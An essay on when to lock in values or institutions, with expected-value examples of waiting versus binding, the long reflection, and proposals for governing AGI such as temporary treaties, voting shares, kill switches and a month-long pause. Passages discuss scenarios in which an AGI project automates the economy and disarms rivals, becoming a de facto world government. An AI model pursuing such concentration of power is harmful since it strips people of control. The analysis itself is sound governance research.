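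Both conceptions apply to the world constitution. If it makes one language compulsory everywhere, later governments lose flexibility, and speakers of other languages lose something that no increase in income would replace. An assessor who scores outcomes with a single number should list losses that income cannot replace separately.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the drafters think there is a 60% chance that their values are right. Binding the future to those values is worth +10 if they are right and −20 if they are wrong, so its expected value is

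0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If the drafters can instead give up 1 to wait and find out, they will bind the future only if their values are right. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

Even confident drafters should usually wait in this example. If they are 80% sure of their values, binding now is worth +4 and waiting is worth +7. Binding now is better only if they are more than 95% sure. Waiting is less valuable if the inquiry may give the wrong answer. With the original 60% confidence and an inquiry that is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth +2.2. If the inquiry is right less than about 64% of the time, they would do better to drop the plan than to wait for the inquiry.

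All this assumes that the choice will still be open when the drafters have their answer. Suppose that a rival might impose its own outcome in the meantime, which is worth −20 to the drafters, and that binding now would prevent this. If the chance that the rival acts first is *p*, waiting is worth

(1 − *p*) × 6 − 20*p* − 1 = 5 − 26*p*.

| Chance that the rival acts first | Value of waiting | Value of binding now |
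|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5 | −2 |
| 10% | +2.4 | −2 |
| 20% | −0.2 | −2 |
| 30% | −2.8 | −2 |
| 50% | −8 | −2 |

Binding now is better if *p* is above about 27%, even though the drafters know no more about their values than before and still expect a loss from binding. The threshold would rise to 64% if the rival's outcome were worth −5 instead of −20.

The rival may be making the same calculation. If each side thinks the other has more than a 27% chance of acting first, both will rush, although each would gain 5 if both waited. An inspection agreement that reduced the chance to 10% would be worth 4.4 to each. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill sees a similar problem in the race to build advanced AI. He argues that American and Chinese leaders would probably both prefer to slow a very rapid explosion in AI capabilities, but that each would be tempted to speed up in secret.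 He is somewhat hopeful because each country would probably discover the other's cheating and could respond, which makes cooperation easier than if they faced the choice only once.

### The lock-in paradox

In his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*, quoted on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill argues that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. If people left everything to competition, he argues, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress the rest. He would protect certain forms of free speech and encourage political experiments. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, similar to antitrust laws.

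A rule that is hard to undo can keep other choices open. For example, a fixed rule that voters can replace their government keeps open who will govern. But a protective rule may turn out to be a mistake. A guarantee of free speech written for human speakers might protect a machine that can talk almost anyone into anything.

MacAskill's broader aim is "viatopia", his term in January 2026 for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a particular final society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. A teenager who doesn't know which career to choose can still see that a good education would help. Similarly, MacAskill thinks people who disagree about the best society could agree on very low risks of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better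 arguments tend to win. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he warned that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can see yet.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes keeping many futures possible, but also making its institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. So viatopia doesn't avoid the paradox, because someone still has to decide which institutions are too important to leave open to change.

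### How long a reflection should last

MacAskill and Ord have both promoted the long reflection, a proposal for using the time that such institutions would gain. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what is ultimately valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that ten billion people might spend 10,000 years on it.

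In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) objects that it would be hard to eliminate the greatest risks first, or to keep a long reflection going for 10,000 years without harming people. He also suspects that moral philosophy has to respond to real situations and would do poorly without them. This objection is strongest against a society that stops changing altogether. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord did not mean his proposal to be exact and would accept something roughly like it.

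The riskier the waiting period, the shorter it should be. In the waiting example, suppose the chance that somebody closes the choice is 0.1% per century and the loss from delay stays at 1. Over 10,000 years the chance is 9.5%, and waiting is still worth about +2.5. At 1% per century, the chance rises to 63% and waiting is worth about −11.5. Waiting for 10,000 years is better than binding now only if the risk stays below about 0.3% per century.

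AI could make the reflection much shorter by doing most of the thinking. Stefan Torges argues in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter (November 2026) that this works better for learning facts than for changing values. AI systems could make discoveries quickly, and people could accept them as they now accept the findings of experts. But Torges thinks people change what they value through experience and practice, which take human lifetimes. Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and tells him that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became wiser. He still wants revenge, because he has not gone through the change himself.

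Torges adds that there may be no single correct way to simulate reflection, so the man would have to choose which simulation to trust. He could hand his decisions to a wiser version of himself, but after thousands of simulated years that version might want a world he would find alien. Torges's argument is weaker if there are moral facts that people would be moved to act on once they understood them. Even if the argument holds, the simulations could be useful evidence. If many different methods of reflection led the man away from revenge, he would have a good reason not to do anything irreversible yet, even if he still wanted to.

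### Hanson's objection to central regulation

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that any central power or "global mob" strong enough to impose a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. He expects central control to make values converge sooner, and suspects that many supporters of regulation believe they already know the best values and want to protect them from competing values that would otherwise win. He doesn't think this is true of MacAskill, but says MacAskill doesn't consider the danger of the regulators he favours. Hanson also has little faith in a long reflection, because he doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

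MacAskill's later work takes the danger more seriously. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he warns that having one country or project lead AI development creates a strong risk of "a single extremely powerful entity". He therefore prefers arrangements that divide power among several companies or democratic countries. A defender of the long reflection can also point out that having no regulator is risky too, because a competitor may take the choice away instead.

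To compare the two risks, suppose there is a 30% chance of a disastrous lock-in without a regulator, and a regulator would reduce the chance of anyone else causing one to 5%. The regulator is then worth creating only if it has less than a 25% chance of causing an equally bad lock-in itself. If it has a 1% chance of doing so every decade, the cumulative chance will reach 25% in about 290 years.

Since Hanson doubts that one AI will suddenly become far more capable than the rest, he would probably put the risk without a regulator well below 30%. Someone who expects such a leap has more reason to accept a regulator, but also to worry about who would control it.

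### Expiry dates and conditions

One way to limit a regulator, or any other commitment, is to set it to expire. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that new major laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests the period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, since 20 years might be far too long if AI systems do centuries' worth of research in that time.

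In the waiting example, suppose the drafters bind the future now but can leave after discovering a mistake, which reduces their total loss from a mistake from 20 to 5. The expected value of binding now rises from −2 to +4. This is better than waiting if the rival's chance of acting first is above about 4%, provided that leaving doesn't let the rival in. If the exit works only half the time, the expected value falls to +1 and the threshold rises to about 15%.

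An expiry date can fail because those who benefit from the rule control its renewal. They may renew it out of habit or abolish the deadline before it arrives, as Uganda's parliament did with presidential term limits. An expiry date can also end something worth keeping. If renewal needs a two-thirds majority, just over a third of the voters could end a successful arms treaty by withholding their votes.

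A commitment can instead last until people have solved a particular problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks such as human extinction. People could continue to use today's safe applications. Unlike a commitment with a fixed end date, the halt would not expire automatically while the problem remained unsolved. But whoever judges the risks would control when it ends. A cautious judge might never lift the halt, and one under commercial or military pressure might lift it too soon.

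MacAskill also suggests rules that start only under certain conditions. Limits on claiming resources in space, for example, could take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept such a rule now because they do not expect it to matter. But whoever was ahead when it took effect would have a strong motive to break it.

### Staged commitments

Founders who cannot agree on a permanent arrangement can start with a temporary one and negotiate the rest later. MacAskill's favourite example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, talks on definitive agreements began in 1969, the agreements took effect in 1973,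 and Intelsat was privatised in 2001 after losing ground to competitors.

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar want a similar arrangement for AGI. They argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever ran the project would decide what its AI systems obey. If those systems quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. MacAskill and Hadshar do not say this will happen, but they think the possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments under explicitly temporary rules.

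MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a vote of all humanity. One reason is that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. Another is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, whereas including all eight billion people adds only about one or two more. This is a reasonable way to compare the coalition with a dictatorship, but billions of people would still have no say in decisions that might be permanent. MacAskill and Hadshar want the countries outside the coalition to receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, partly so that they have less reason to attack the project.

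MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), sets a deadline for definitive arrangements of five years after the development of AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat's success is limited evidence that such a deadline would work, since a satellite network could not overpower its members. If AGI led to superintelligence within months, the project's leaders might be able to ignore everyone else well before the five years ended. A deadline before the project built AGI would give the other members more bargaining power, though they would know less about what they were governing.

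### Who may reopen the question

Voting rules determine who can use an exit. In the draft treaty, the United States holds 52% of the shares and the eight other founding members hold 15% between them. Another 10% is set aside for countries that follow the rules, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI systems, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four of the nine founders.

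Small details of such rules can matter a lot. Companies may buy shares in the project but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted votes only among countries, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It could then reach two thirds without any other country, and only the need for the founders' separate approval would restrain it.

Besides votes, MacAskill's treaty would rely on physical and technical safeguards. The data centres would be spread among the founding countries, with kill switches that every founder's leaders could use. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and running it would require at least two thirds of them. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but they could also let a frightened or malicious leader stop it. If each of nine leaders had a 1% chance per year of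 using a switch wrongly, and any switch could stop the whole project, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 9% per year.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that is stable against everything except endorsed sources of change, such as voting. This faces a similar difficulty, because people can manipulate an endorsed source. Suppose two countries have 100 million citizens each, and everyone has one vote. If one country creates 900 million digital citizens, it will have 91% of the votes without breaking any rule. MacAskill and Hadshar would prevent this by fixing each country's voting power in advance. But if the two countries' voting power stays equal while one population grows tenfold for ordinary reasons, each of its citizens will have a tenth as much influence as a citizen of the other country. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension but don't resolve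 it.

Founders could let an independent court decide whether a vote reflected a genuine change of mind or manipulation. The court would protect citizens from designed or deceived majorities, but it could also reject any result it disliked.

### A month to negotiate

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a way to schedule some of these decisions. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would declare when an intelligence explosion had begun. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI makes technology advance far faster than before. The United States would promise in advance to respond to the declaration by pausing development of its most advanced AI for one month and holding a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on issues such as new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings,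 and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

The timing is meant to make the wait as valuable as possible. The delegates could use better AI advice than anyone has today, and no country would yet be so far ahead that it could ignore the others' threats. An early announcement would also give governments and researchers a date to prepare for. MacAskill admits that the plan works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead, and that it would come too late if the explosion took days. The plan could also go wrong if the panel declared an explosion that never came.

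The convention could cause lock-in as well as delay it. MacAskill expects the United States to make the final decisions, and delegates with a month to settle a dozen enormous questions might accept whatever draft was ready. They could correct mistakes more easily if most of the treaties they signed were temporary, or if they used the month mainly to agree on a longer pause.

### Deals that cannot wait

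Waiting can also destroy an agreement that everyone would welcome today. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals are attractive only while nobody knows the outcome. Suppose that two countries are equally likely to win control of 100 units of future resources, and that the value each places on resources is the square root of the amount it gets. If the winner takes everything, each country has an even chance of a value of 10 or 0, so its expected value is 5. If they agree in advance to split the resources equally, each is certain of about 7.1. Once they know who has won, the winner has no selfish reason to sign.

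This is an exception to the argument from option value, because the opportunity disappears once the new information arrives. But people who sign such deals early may misunderstand what they are giving away. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends requiring the parties to first demonstrate that they understand the deal, limiting the share of future resources anyone can stake, and providing some way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. Cancellation needs strict limits, because otherwise anyone who loses from a deal could claim to have misunderstood it.

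### When nobody knows where the tipping point is

Most of these designs assume that people will recognise when a choice is about to close. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, ask "who should decide, when, and under what constraints" if people will not recognise that moment. In their model, an activity such as burning fossil fuel brings immediate benefits but adds to a growing stock of damage. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe can happen at any time, at a constant rate Δ. The tipping point is either at zero, so that society crossed it at the start, or at some higher level.

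If the initial probability that it is at zero is *q*, then after *t* years without a catastrophe the probability falls to

*q*e^(−Δ*t*) / (1 − *q* + *q*e^(−Δ*t*)).

For example, if *q* is 50% and the catastrophe rate is 5% a year, the probability falls to about 18% after 30 safe years. An ideal planner considers this evidence and how present actions affect it. If society adds to the stock slowly, the stock takes longer to reach any given level, so society's survival to that point is better evidence that the tipping point still lies ahead.

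Real constitutions cannot specify the right action for every level of the stock, so they leave the decision to a series of officials. In the model, each official takes office with the same fixed belief and ignores the evidence from the years society has survived. Officials who are too pessimistic act too recklessly. The more certain they are that society has already crossed the tipping point, the less they hold back, because restraint could then no longer prevent the danger and the best policy would be to enjoy the benefits while they last.

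Guillouet and Martimort show that a temporary cap on early activity can then help if the higher tipping point is either near enough or far enough away. If officials are instead too confident that the tipping point lies ahead, the best rule may be a floor that makes them do more than they would choose. The founders have to know which mistake their successors will make, because a cap would make things worse if the founders expected fatalists and got officials who were already too cautious.

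The model is about environmental damage, but officials could make the same mistake about political lock-in. A government that wrongly believes its rivals have already settled the future may see no reason to limit its own power. Guillouet and Martimort expect fewer blunt caps to be needed where institutions, such as independent agencies with long horizons, preserve knowledge when governments change. An agency that made each new government consider the 30 safe years could correct officials who were too pessimistic, without forcing more caution on those who were already cautious enough.
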